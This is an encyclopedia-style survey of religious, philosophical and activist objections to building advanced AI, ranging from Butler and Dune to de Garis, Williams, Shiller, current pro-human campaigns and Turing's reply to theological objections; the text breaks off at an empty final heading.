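# Religious and ideological opposition to artificial intelligence development

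## Who opposes AI on these grounds, and what they object to

Religious and ideological opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) rests on a belief about what people may rightly make, or about who should inherit the world. It differs from complaints about lost jobs or biased software, and from the fear that its makers will lose control of a powerful system.

Four groups of people oppose AI on religious or ideological grounds. Some religious believers think that building an artificial mind takes over a role that belongs to God, or demeans the human beings God made. Some people, religious or not, want the future to belong to biological humans, and would mourn humanity's replacement by machines even if it happened gently. (The AI researcher Hugo de Garis called this camp the Terrans, and called their adversaries, who favour building godlike machines, the Cosmists.) Others think it wrong to create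 minds that could suffer. A fringe sees AI as the newest part of a technological system that threatens humanity or nature, and wants to bring that system down.

Their arguments depend on a few terms. A *digital mind* is a mind running on computer hardware that has, or might have, experiences of its own, such as pain or boredom. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about such minds, counting only computer systems with a real capacity for subjective experience. Under that definition, a simulated human brain might qualify, but a program that outthinks everyone and feels nothing would not. *Superintelligence* is defined only by ability, and means an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. A system could be either one without being the other. An *existential catastrophe* is an event that ends humanity or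 permanently destroys its prospects. Extinction in a war with machines would clearly qualify, but people disagree about whether a comfortable decline, with machines carrying on in humanity's place, would too.

Whether anyone will ever build a digital mind is uncertain. Caviola and Saad surveyed people in February and March 2025, and the median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one will exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. They warn that they probably recruited too many people who already thought the subject important, but they also cite a larger survey in which both AI researchers and members of the US public gave 2050 as the year by which the chance reaches 50%.

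### Campaigners who fear only loss of control

Many of the best-known campaigners against superintelligence belong to none of the four kinds. The protest movement PauseAI, for example, wants to ban more powerful general-purpose systems only "until we know how to build provably safe AI" and have it under democratic control. Its proposal would leave almost all existing AI legal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns starkly about superintelligence, reject hostility to machines as such. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page that accompanies the book, they call themselves technophiles and deny having written a tribal "AIs bad, humans good" screed. They say their love for friends and neighbours feels much like their love for whatever strange minds humanity might one day build. They object to rushing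 to superintelligence because they believe it will ruin the hope of such minds along with everything else.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, launched a statement on superintelligence that is also conditional. More than 700 people had signed by the day of the launch, AFP reported in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories ask for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, so proof of safety alone would not satisfy them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders,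 Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement).

### Two test questions

Two hypothetical questions separate these campaigners from people who object on principle. The *safety question* is whether a person would still object if someone proved that the AI would never kill, overpower or disobey the people in charge of it. The *feeling question* is whether a person would still object if someone proved that the AI feels nothing. Nobody can prove either today, but the answers show what an objection depends on.

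| Who objects | Does the objection remain if the AI is safe? | Does it remain if the AI feels nothing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious believers | Usually yes: obedience does not make an act of presumption right | Usually yes, though a worry about making a new soul or person lapses |
| People who favour biological humanity | Yes: a harmless machine can still take humanity's place | Yes, and for some it grows stronger |
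| People who think it wrong to make minds that could suffer | Yes: a machine that is safe for humans can still be miserable | No |
| Enemies of the technological system | Yes: the system is the enemy, and AI that works well strengthens it | Yes |
| Campaigners who fear only loss of control | No, though some also require public consent | Yes: an unfeeling machine can still kill |

These are typical answers, but individuals depart from them. Religious leaders, for example, do not always object on religious grounds. Two American evangelicals who signed the superintelligence statement explained their reasons in comments that Hardin collected. Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Proof that the machines were safe would answer the objection about danger but might not answer the moral one. Walter Kim warned against a rush to build "machines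 and mechanisms we cannot control". Taken alone, this is a fear of losing control, which an atheist could share.

For people who worry about suffering, the objection depends in principle on whether AI systems can feel, which is hard to establish. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected a sizable number of digital minds to claim experiences or ask for legal protection. They also expected a minority of unfeeling systems to make such claims falsely, and a minority of digital minds to deny experiences they did have. Asking a system whether it feels will therefore not settle the question. Some philosophers fear that people will keep treating AI systems as mere tools after some have begun to feel, and so harm them on a large scale. That risk is reason enough to object before anyone knows whether a given system feels.

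Specialists were divided when Caviola and Saad asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, though their answers leaned slightly towards good. Supporters said it would allow time to prepare. Sceptics said it might delay protective measures and push the creation of the first digital minds into a period when more is at stake. Respondents also disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad on balance.

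Some opponents of AI object to the entire technological system. Lubrano (2025), in *Stop the Machines*, describes their central belief that technology is a single "megamachine" that fuses people and devices and so cannot be reformed piece by piece. He finds this belief in three movements that are otherwise hostile to one another. Insurrectionary anarchists fear a "prison-society" run by a technical elite. Eco-extremists claim to fight on behalf of wild nature. Eco-fascists think technology cuts the tie between a race and its land. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, who killed three people, influenced all three movements. According to *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, a history from the homeland-security news site HSToday, he held that human beings are biologically unable to adapt to technological society and that the system ensnares even those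 nominally in control of it. Someone who believes this would not be reassured by a well-behaved AI.

Not all of these opponents want to benefit humanity. Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial society for the benefit of human beings and treated any gain to nature as secondary. But the eco-extremist group Individualists Tending Toward Wildness, which began in Mexico in 2011, has declared war on humanism and on "the human race". Someone who wants biological humans to inherit the future has more in common with Yudkowsky and Soares than with that group.

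Religious believers, people who favour biological humanity and enemies of the technological system mostly give the same answers to the two questions. The most useful way to tell them apart is to ask what they would allow. Someone who favours biological humanity can welcome a narrow program that helps to cure a disease, provided it never becomes a successor to humanity. Many believers could accept the same program as a tool. An enemy of the technological system would want to get rid of both the program and the laboratory.

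Some evidence suggests that such unconditional objections are common among those who oppose AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper reporting two studies of attitudes to four applications of AI, found that most participants did not oppose its use, but most of those who did indicated that their view would not change even if AI proved beneficial. The paper's explanation is that people have a moral intuition first and find reasons for it afterwards. These findings bear on the safety question only indirectly, because participants were judging uses of AI and not the creation of a superintelligence or a digital mind. It is also easy to say in a survey that nothing would change one's mind. A refusal to weigh benefits does not show that a view is unreasoned, since a person who thinks slavery is wrong would also refuse to reconsider on hearing that it was profitable.

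### Mixed motives and peaceful means

One person may hold several of these grounds, and public statements often combine them. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has more than 900 individual signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Faith groups and labour unions joined the coalition behind it, as Dawn reported in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The signatories ask for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. They attach no conditions to their statement that "AI systems should not be designed such that they deserve personhood."

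People can sign that line for quite different reasons. Some may fear that digital minds would suffer, some may want to prevent rivals to biological humanity, and some religious believers may hold that engineers should not make persons. The preamble also condemns an "influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity. Opinion polls leave people's reasons unclear too. In a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely US voters published with the declaration, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, but the figure does not show how many would still object if it were proven safe.

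Most opponents of every kind act peacefully, by signing declarations, lobbying, preaching and marching. Even hostility to technology in general has been largely non-violent. The neo-Luddites of the 1980s warned that technology was damaging the environment and human relationships, and Lubrano places Kaczynski at the extreme end of that tradition. Lubrano calls today's anti-technology extremists a fringe, and thinks that heavy-handed security measures could confirm their account of society. Some violence has occurred, however, and HSToday lists threats against data centres and attacks on public figures such as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, among the reasons for growing concern.

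### From Samuel Butler to *Dune*

The idea that people should destroy machines because of what they might become is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, later a well-known English novelist. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He suggested that watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century much as living animals descend from extinct ones, and that usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He argued that people were "creating our own successors" because they were giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves.

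Butler expected humanity's successors, the machines, to treat people without cruelty, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would depend on human beings to breed and repair them. He thought humanity would probably be better off tame than wild. He still concluded that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", with no exceptions. His objection therefore applies even if the machines are safe, because the injury lies in humanity losing first place. He calls this subjection bondage, but offers almost no argument that a comfortable form of it is worth a war to prevent.

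Butler was trying out an argument, and it is unclear how seriously he meant it. His readers could not tell which side he was on. He rewrote the letter twice, and it grew into "The Book of the Machines", the chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) in which a similar treatise has persuaded a remote people to destroy their machinery. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied that he was laughing at Darwin and hinted that his target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he declined to name.

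A century later, the American novelist Frank Herbert gave the idea its most quoted form in *Dune* (1965), which is set long after a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad. Sci Phi Journal reads the name as an allusion to Samuel Butler, while the Pessimists Archive, in *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, says only that people think Butler's letter inspired it. Herbert's glossary describes the revolt as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots", and gives its chief commandment, which survives in the novel's scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

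In Herbert's novels, as the essayist Gwern Branwen reads them in *Dune notes*, people willingly hand their thinking over to machines, hoping to be free, and other men who own machines enslave them. Branwen argues that the Jihad was not a war against killer robots. The rebels' slogan is "Man may not be replaced", which Branwen thinks would be an odd response to murderous computers, since banning autonomous machines would have been enough. A character in a later volume explains that the rebels were fighting "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* finds that the rebels feared the people who designed and controlled the machines more than the machines themselves. Both readings have support in the text, but the commandment is broader than either, since it forbids the likeness of a mind regardless of who owns it or whether it feels.

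In *Without Me You're Nothing*, a book about home computers that Branwen quotes, Herbert dismissed the triumph of computer intelligence over human intelligence as a "scare story" that "ain't gonna happen". Some readers have nonetheless treated the Jihad as a plan of action. James Poulos, the author of *Human Forever* (2021), recalls in The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!* that people kept asking him when the real one would begin, and that some assumed he supported it. He wrote the article to declare his strong opposition to it.

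## The preference for a future of biological humans

Butler and Herbert treated the quarrel over humanity's successors in satire and fiction, but Hugo de Garis, who ran a project in China to build an artificial brain, expected it to become a real political conflict. In *The Artilect War* (2008), he predicted that humanity would split into three camps over whether to build "artilects", his name for godlike artificial intellects. The Cosmists want to build artilects and would make doing so a kind of religion in which humanity is the stepping stone to a higher form of being. They find human concerns petty beside a universe billions of years old. The Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. The Terrans oppose both of these camps.

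In de Garis's account, the Terrans' chief worry is that artilects would come to see people as pests and wipe them out, so they conclude that they must strike first. A Terran parent would also be horrified to watch a child become something utterly alien. Terrans would reject Cyborgs because so little of an advanced Cyborg would still be human. De Garis estimates that a brain processes about 10^16 bits a second and that a handheld artilect could process 10^40, so the brain of a person who combined the two would do about one part in a trillion trillion of the processing. Terrans would complain that engineers who evolved artilects instead of designing them could not predict how the artilects would behave, and that Cosmists were selfishly gambling with other people's lives.

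Proof that artilects were safe would answer the complaints about unpredictability and gambling, but it would not comfort the parent or make the Cyborg acceptable. Only the last two objections express a preference for biological humans as such. De Garis was also forecasting what Terrans would say, not reporting it. He was building artificial brains himself and described his feelings as highly ambivalent.

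At the end of his talks, de Garis usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe humanity out. The result was generally between 60/40 and 40/60, and he inferred that so even a split would make the conflict more bitter. The votes are weak evidence for that, because people who choose to attend a talk about artilects are unlike the general public, they voted just after hearing him make his case, and he gives no headcounts. His question also tied the machines to the risk of extermination, so someone who would welcome harmless successors might still have voted no.

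### Loyalty to one's own kind

*Human partiality* is the view that humans may, or should, favour the survival of their own kind over that of other minds. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended it in an essay that even one of its critics, the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu, considers the most sophisticated defence available. Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2008), has animals and imaginary aliens in mind, not computers, but his argument carries over. It runs roughly as follows:

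1. The universe has no point of view. Things are important only to someone, so human beings are neither important nor unimportant in the scheme of things.
2. People who favour humans therefore need not believe that humans are the best creatures. They need only mean that humans matter more to them.
3. "It's a human being" already works as a reason. On hearing that people are trapped in a burning building, rescuers set out without asking how rational or self-aware those people are.
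4. Anyone who wants to put a test such as rationality in its place must explain why rationality matters. If it matters because people value it, they value being human as well. If it is supposed to be simply better, the idea of cosmic importance has crept back in.
5. Loyalty to one's species is therefore a coherent ethical idea, and its rivals have no firmer foundation.

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer is the best-known opponent of this view. He calls the preference "speciesism" and compares it to racism and sexism. Singer argues that how serious it is to kill a being depends on its own capacities, such as self-awareness, and not on its species. Williams replies that the comparison is inexact because racists seldom appeal to skin colour alone. When challenged, they make further claims, usually false, about intelligence or character, whereas people cite someone's humanity without giving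 a further reason. Williams admits that this difference does not prove the preference is justified.

The two also disagree about impartiality. Many utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, correct for bias by imagining an observer who feels all suffering equally. Williams thinks that anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to destroy the planet. Singer answers that the observer would feel the world's happiness too, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect the observer to want that. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that no sane mind could absorb so much suffering, whatever pleasures came with it. That is a good reason not to model one's life on the observer, but a weaker one for thinking that suffering counts for less when it happens to a stranger of another species.

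In his hardest case, Williams imagines reasonable, benevolent aliens with long experience of running peaceful societies, who propose to rid humans painlessly of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams expects utilitarians to collaborate. He then supposes that these fair-minded and well-informed aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who had given up loyalty to their species could not be sure that their wish to resist was anything more than another self-serving prejudice, and for Williams the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

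In a reply that Grau quotes, Singer calls it far-fetched to imagine that a fair judge would ever decide to remove humanity. But if that really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu would let people resist out of self-interest, but Grau thinks this changes the subject, since Williams asked whether resistance could be morally right. Grau doubts that argument will ever settle the matter, because Singer is willing to accept the consequence that Williams presents as absurd.

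Williams's argument gives opponents of AI only limited support. Part of his case for treating animals differently is that they cannot ask humans to justify themselves, so the only question is how humans should treat them. He says this would not be true of newcomers who could argue back, as digital minds, if they ever exist, probably could. Williams also acknowledges the lies and "sheer violence" that often accompany appeals to group loyalty, and he leaves open how much weight loyalty to the species should carry.

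### Keeping what already exists

Another defence of humanity's future does not appeal to loyalty. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011), a left-wing political philosopher, describes a non-partisan conservatism, a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He starts from the idea that a person can care about a particular valuable thing for itself, and not just for the amount of value in it. Someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly finer one treats the first as if only its amount of beauty mattered. There is therefore a reason to keep the first statue, and to regret its loss, even if the exchange would increase the total value. If humanity is valuable in itself, there is the same sort of reason to keep it, even if its replacements would be happier or wiser.

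In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2020) distinguishes two reasons to want humanity to survive. One is to maximise the number of happy lives, a purpose that happy digital lives would serve equally well. The other is that sustaining humanity is the fitting response to its value in its own right. On this second view, a planet full of contented machines would not obviously make up for the loss of humanity.

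Nebel (2021) argues in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that Cohen's principle is too broad as it stands. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, but nobody has a reason to keep one when a better one is available. A chalk drawing on a pavement may be beautiful, but no one need preserve it forever. Nebel also thinks scholars would have reason to destroy a worthwhile medieval forgery if doing so recovered the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. The difficulty for Cohen's followers is to explain why humanity is more like a statue than a chalk drawing, given that most species eventually die out.

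Cohen's bias is also not absolute, as a review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* points out. It gives a reason not to replace a statue with a somewhat better one, but defenders of replacement promise an enormous improvement, which may outweigh that reason.

### Human nature and dignity

The third argument came out of disputes over genetics. *What is Bioconservatism?* (Suuronen, 2024) uses the term for a kind of conservatism that developed in response to human enhancement technologies. Its leading figures include Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Both wrote mainly about cloning and the genetic design of children, so applying their views to digital minds requires further argument.

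Kass holds that the best things in human life, such as love, courage and parenthood, depend on having a body, being born to parents and knowing that one will die. He thinks a creature without those conditions might be cleverer and more comfortable, but could not have those goods in the form that gives human life its dignity. This argument holds only if the goods really depend on the biological conditions and nothing comparable could develop under different ones. Kass adds that revulsion at some technologies can express wisdom that people cannot fully put into words.

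In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas is concerned with equality. People can regard themselves as the authors of their own lives, and as one another's equals, partly because no other person designed them. A child whose parents chose its genes has been shaped by someone else's intentions and can never return the favour or revise the decision. Habermas fears that this would damage both the child's sense of freedom and the equal standing of the two generations. A digital mind would be the work of designers through and through, so his worry would apply to it with greater force. (Papal criticism of transhumanism, the movement for remaking humans through technology, includes a religious relative of these arguments.)

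The philosopher Nick Bostrom answered both men in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He distinguishes dignity as moral status, which entitles a being to respect, from dignity as a quality of character, which comes in degrees, and he sees no reason why a posthuman could not have both. Against Habermas, he argues that a person whose parents selected her genes has as much choice about her life as one whose genes came by chance. This reply is persuasive about freedom, since nobody chooses their own genes. It does less to answer the worry about equality, because parents who select a child's genes may do so with plans for her.

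Critics often accuse bioconservatives of being merely attached to the status quo. The New Atlantis rejects that charge in defense of *Beyond Therapy*, a 2003 report by a US presidential council that Kass chaired, and argues that there is a reasoned case against certain enhancements. The strength of such a case depends on the enhancement, so a good argument against choosing a child's genes does not by itself show that a future of biological humans is preferable.

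### The case for replacement

*Replacement* means a future in which digital minds take humanity's place, by force or peacefully. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should bring this about peacefully. Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to make artificial minds that resemble human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that they can leave out vices such as cruelty. He starts from a principle that most people accept, that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice changes who those generations will be. He can find no clear line between this principle and a duty to make small sacrifices that would greatly benefit future generations. Since land, energy and materials are finite, and would support better lives if artificial creatures had them, he concludes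 that humans should "engineer the extinction of the human race".

He means this to happen gently, without force or suicide, and he would not stop anyone from having children. Each generation would be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He describes this as the "good and decent" thing for the species to do, but does not call it an obligation.

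Shiller answers both Cohen and Kass. He argues that if struggle and mortality give life depth, engineers can build creatures that struggle and die, and can choose the amounts that do the most good. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given humans exactly the right lifespan and amount of misery. If the worry is a loss of variety, artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and a token number of humans could live on in small communities. Naturalness, the fact of having arisen from undirected forces, is the only thing designers could never copy, and he considers it ad hoc to treat it as a supreme virtue.

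The weakest point in Shiller's argument is the phrase about small cost. He measures cost by the comfort of the people alive during the change, and by that measure it may be low. Someone who cares about humanity's survival would count the end of humanity itself as a very large cost. Shiller calls that attachment a bias, but this reply works only if Singer is right in his dispute with Williams. Shiller acknowledges that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

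Dan Faggella, an American who runs an AI research firm, has a more ambitious version. He writes of a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. He believes that life's continuing growth in awareness and power is what matters, that humanity is one stage in that growth, and that no species lasts forever. He also thinks that companies racing one another are likely to build something unworthy, and he favours international coordination to prevent it, so he and a Terran could support the same treaty for now.

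Williams would ask who decides what is worthy, since he denies that a cosmic standard exists. If the standard is human, people are choosing an heir by their own values, and they are equally free to choose their own descendants. Faggella can still hold his position, since people do sometimes value things greater than themselves, but he can no longer claim that it is more objective than loyalty to one's kind.

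### A gentle extinction

Suppose people everywhere live in comfort and choose to have fewer and fewer children, until the last human dies after 300 years. Happy digital descendants carry on and remember humanity with affection. Nobody has killed, deceived or coerced anyone.

Fading out over three centuries would require lower birth rates than the story suggests. Three centuries is about ten generations, so for a population of eight billion to fall to none in that time, each generation would have to be roughly a tenth the size of the last, which means about one child for every five women. South Korea, which has had one of the lowest birth rates ever recorded, had about 0.72 children per woman in 2023. If the whole world kept to that rate for 300 years, roughly 200,000 people would remain, which is closer to Shiller's token communities than to extinction. A complete fading-out would require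 almost everyone in every generation to agree to it, and a critic may reasonably doubt that so much agreement could be spontaneous.

If every individual human has lived well, a person loyal to fellow humans has nobody to defend. An objection based on loyalty must therefore rest on loyalty to the species itself, much as someone may mourn a dying language even though the grandchildren of its last speakers are happy speaking another. Williams's phrase, loyalty to "one's species", seems to allow this, but his examples all involve outsiders who want to rule or remove people who already exist.

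Versions of the argument for preserving valuable things also differ on whether the outcome is regrettable. Cohen's principle and Frick's view of humanity's own value both give a reason to regret it. Nebel prefers a narrower conservatism that protects valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, out of concern for their good. That version offers no objection here unless humanity as a whole has a good of its own. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the reason for preserving things to the pain of breaking attachments, and people who had stopped wanting children might have little attachment left to break. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, suggests that artificial descendants could add meaning to human lives, because people care that lives somewhat like theirs will continue after they die.

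Dignity is the weakest ground for objecting to the fading-out of humanity. No one alters or degrades the humans, and Habermas would object to how their descendants came to exist. Kass could say that a people who no longer want children have already lost something important, but that criticizes the way they live and would hold even if no machines took over.

The descendants could instead be *uploads*, computer simulations of the last humans' brains, with their memories and characters. This case tests whether "human" refers to biology or to a way of life. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon. He expects that nobody would much mind, and infers that species does not matter. Grau answers that the everyday idea of a human being has never depended on a genetic code, so the silicon neighbours would count as human. His answer defends loyalty to humanity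 against Savulescu's objection, but a Terran might not welcome it. If silicon neighbours are human, uploads who fall in love and bury their dead may be human too, in which case humanity has not ended. Anyone who still objects must care about biology itself or doubt that an upload is the same person as the original. Cohen's principle partly supports that doubt, since a perfect copy of a statue is a different statue.

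In a future of enhanced humans, no one dies out. Each generation accepts modest improvements, and after 300 years people's descendants are as capable as any artilect. Because the family line is unbroken, an objection must rest on human nature rather than descent. Nebel imagines a similar case in which All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen loved, takes in undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. The college still exists, but most of what Cohen wanted to keep has gone. De Garis's Terrans would object to the enhanced humans as strongly as to machines. Habermas would object if parents had enhanced their children, but would have much less reason to object if adults had enhanced themselves.

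In a final variation, humans fade out and leave the Earth to kindly aliens, who are as happy as the digital descendants but owe nothing to human parents or culture. Someone who minds this more than the original story has been thinking of the digital descendants as family, and values shared heritage more than biology. Someone who minds both equally does prefer biological humans in particular. Shiller's reasoning seems to favour the aliens too, if they would make better use of the planet's resources, which may trouble readers who found the idea of digital children touching.

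### The pro-human campaigns

Public campaigns in 2025 and 2026 adopted much of this language, usually with a more modest meaning. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* condemns a "race to replace", but its signatories mainly fear that machines will take over people's roles, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labour unions, added a statement calling work "an essential element of human dignity". This idea of dignity is very different from Kass's, and someone could endorse it without having any view about digital successors.

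Some of the declaration's supporters go further. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, as calling the movement an "immune response" to the race to replace humans and saying that ordinary Americans were "fighting for a human future". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a US research group, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". His objection would apply even if the technology were safe, and it is closer to the Terran position than the declaration's demands for oversight, off-switches and legal liability are.

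The institute has also paid for an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, which has a budget of up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement (2026), Megan Garcia, who sued an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, objected to what existing products do to children. She said that "families, teachers, and doctors should care for our kids", not machines built to attract clicks.

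Another group, Humans in Control (2026), says AI should help people, not replace them, and wants a verifiable international agreement "to not build AI we cannot control". Because the agreement would cover only AI that cannot be controlled, the group is closer to the campaigners who fear only loss of control. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and it hopes to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US election.

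Joe Allen is among the most prominent activists who oppose replacement on principle. He was a correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* and argued his case in *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (2023). The Verge (2026) identifies him as a senior fellow at Humans First, which says it gives everyday Americans a voice in AI policy. The group's public work is much less philosophical than his book. Spitfire News attended a meeting in a church where Allen sat at the back while three organisers from left-wing backgrounds spoke about everyday worries and promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 technology companies and their major investors. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile opinion piece, alleges that people linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worked on AI risk, founded Humans First and recruited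 Allen to win over the right.

The poll published with the declaration does not show how many people share Allen's view. In the poll, 80% preferred to keep humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits. The Future of Life Institute presents the results as a rejection of the race towards "human replacement", but a Cosmist who wanted to build humanity's successors slowly and carefully could have given the same answer.

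## Religious objections to building artificial minds

Unlike people who prefer a future of biological humans because of what humanity is worth to human beings, religious objectors argue from what God has made and what they believe he keeps for himself. They often conflate three claims that need different support. The *impossibility claim* is that a machine cannot have a mind or a soul. The *usurpation claim* is that anyone who makes an artificial mind takes over a role that belongs to God, or "plays God". The *idolatry claim* is that it is wrong to treat a machine as a person or a god.

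The impossibility claim weakens the usurpation claim, because if nobody can make an artificial mind, there is no such act to forbid. The idolatry claim depends only partly on the impossibility claim. Treating a machine as a person is a mistake only if the machine is not one. But worshipping a machine would be wrong for a Jew, Christian or Muslim even if it had a mind, just as it is wrong to worship an emperor.

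In June 2023, delegates of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. It states that "God alone has the power to create life" and that no technology will ever be able to usurp his sovereignty. By this reasoning, building AI does not usurp God's power, so the delegates did not ask anyone to stop. They called on governments and companies to develop AI with great care, and on believers to approach it with hope instead of "uncritical embrace or fearful rejection".

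One reply from believers who want to keep the usurpation claim is that an attempt can be wrong even when it is bound to fail. In Genesis, the builders of Babel want a tower that reaches heaven. No tower could, but God still scatters them, and on the usual reading their offence is pride. This reply works, but it applies only to engineers who set out to make a mind or a god, not to the much larger number who want to build something like a better translation program.

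Believers can also compare an artificial mind to a forged banknote. A forger cannot create money, but the law has good reason to stop him. Likewise, a machine that passes for a person could draw people away from God and from one another, whether or not it has a mind. This worry is serious, but it has become the idolatry claim, and honest labelling might largely address it.

A more modest believer could say that machines probably cannot have souls and that nobody should try to find out. This position is consistent, and it may be what many people mean. But those who hold it have to give up the certainty usually found in religious statements that machines cannot have souls.

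### Could God give a machine a soul?

The British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave the classic reply to religious doubts about thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). As he stated the objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given such a soul to every man and woman but not to any animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think.

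Turing rejected this argument entirely, but he tried to answer it in theological terms. Believers agree that God cannot do what is logically impossible, such as making one equal to two. Giving an elephant a soul is not logically impossible, so saying that God could not do it limits his omnipotence. Turing supposed that God would do so only if a mutation had also given the elephant a brain good enough to serve the soul's needs. He thought the same reasoning applied to machines and only seemed harder to accept. Engineers who built a suitable machine would no more be "irreverently usurping His power of creating souls" than parents are when they have children, because in both cases people provide a home for a soul that God creates.

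Turing's argument is aimed at both the impossibility claim and the usurpation claim, and it works better against the first. Omnipotence shows that God *could* give a machine a soul, but the objection as Turing worded it is only that God *has not* done so. A Christian can grant the point about the elephant and still believe, on the authority of scripture, that God gives immortal souls to human beings alone. Turing does establish that nobody can rule out thinking machines just by appealing to God's power. The impossibility claim has to rest on revelation or on a philosophical account of what a soul is. Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, defended the theological objection and argued that it is harder to dismiss than Turing and most later writers have assumed.

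Turing's arguments about religion were not his best. To show that Christian views of the soul are arbitrary, he cited a supposed Muslim belief that women have no souls, but the Quran promises paradise to both believing men and believing women. He also suspected that the theological objection is popular because people want to feel superior to the rest of creation. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the objection is sound. He called his reply "mere speculation" and said theological arguments did not much impress him.

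The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *The redemption of artificial intelligence* (2015) replies to his comparison with parenthood and considers whether Mormon belief offers a model for making artificial souls. In the account most widely accepted among Mormons, a Heavenly Father and a Heavenly Mother begot human spirits in a process at least analogous to physical procreation. The article finds a great weakness in the analogy with AI, and uses the Christian writer C. S. Lewis's distinction between begetting and making to explain it. Lewis wrote in *Mere Christianity* that parents beget a child of their own kind, whereas a sculptor makes a statue, which is of a different kind. On this view, engineers who build an AI are not doing what parents do. But Lewis's distinction shows only that a machine would not be human, and leaves open whether it might think.

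Catholic teaching offers a stronger reply to Turing. The Catholic Church holds that God creates every human soul directly, including the soul of a child conceived in a laboratory. Yet in *Donum Vitae* (1987) the Vatican condemned in vitro fertilisation, but said that parents must welcome any child born from it as a gift from God. A believer can therefore hold that God gave a being its soul and that people were wrong to create it in that way. If this is right, Turing's conclusion does not follow, because God might give a machine a soul even if its builders were wrong to make it. They and everyone else would then have duties towards it.

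Some Christians go further than Turing and welcome artificial minds. IEET's *All Christians Believe in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from an institute sympathetic to human enhancement, points out that Christians already believe God made human intelligence, so being made does not rule out having a mind. The essay treats human invention as a natural continuation of God's creative work. A critic can accept the premise and object that it matters who the maker is. Habermas, who feared that designed children would lose their equal standing, argued that a divine creator does not compromise human freedom because God, unlike a human designer, is not one of our peers.

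### The image of God

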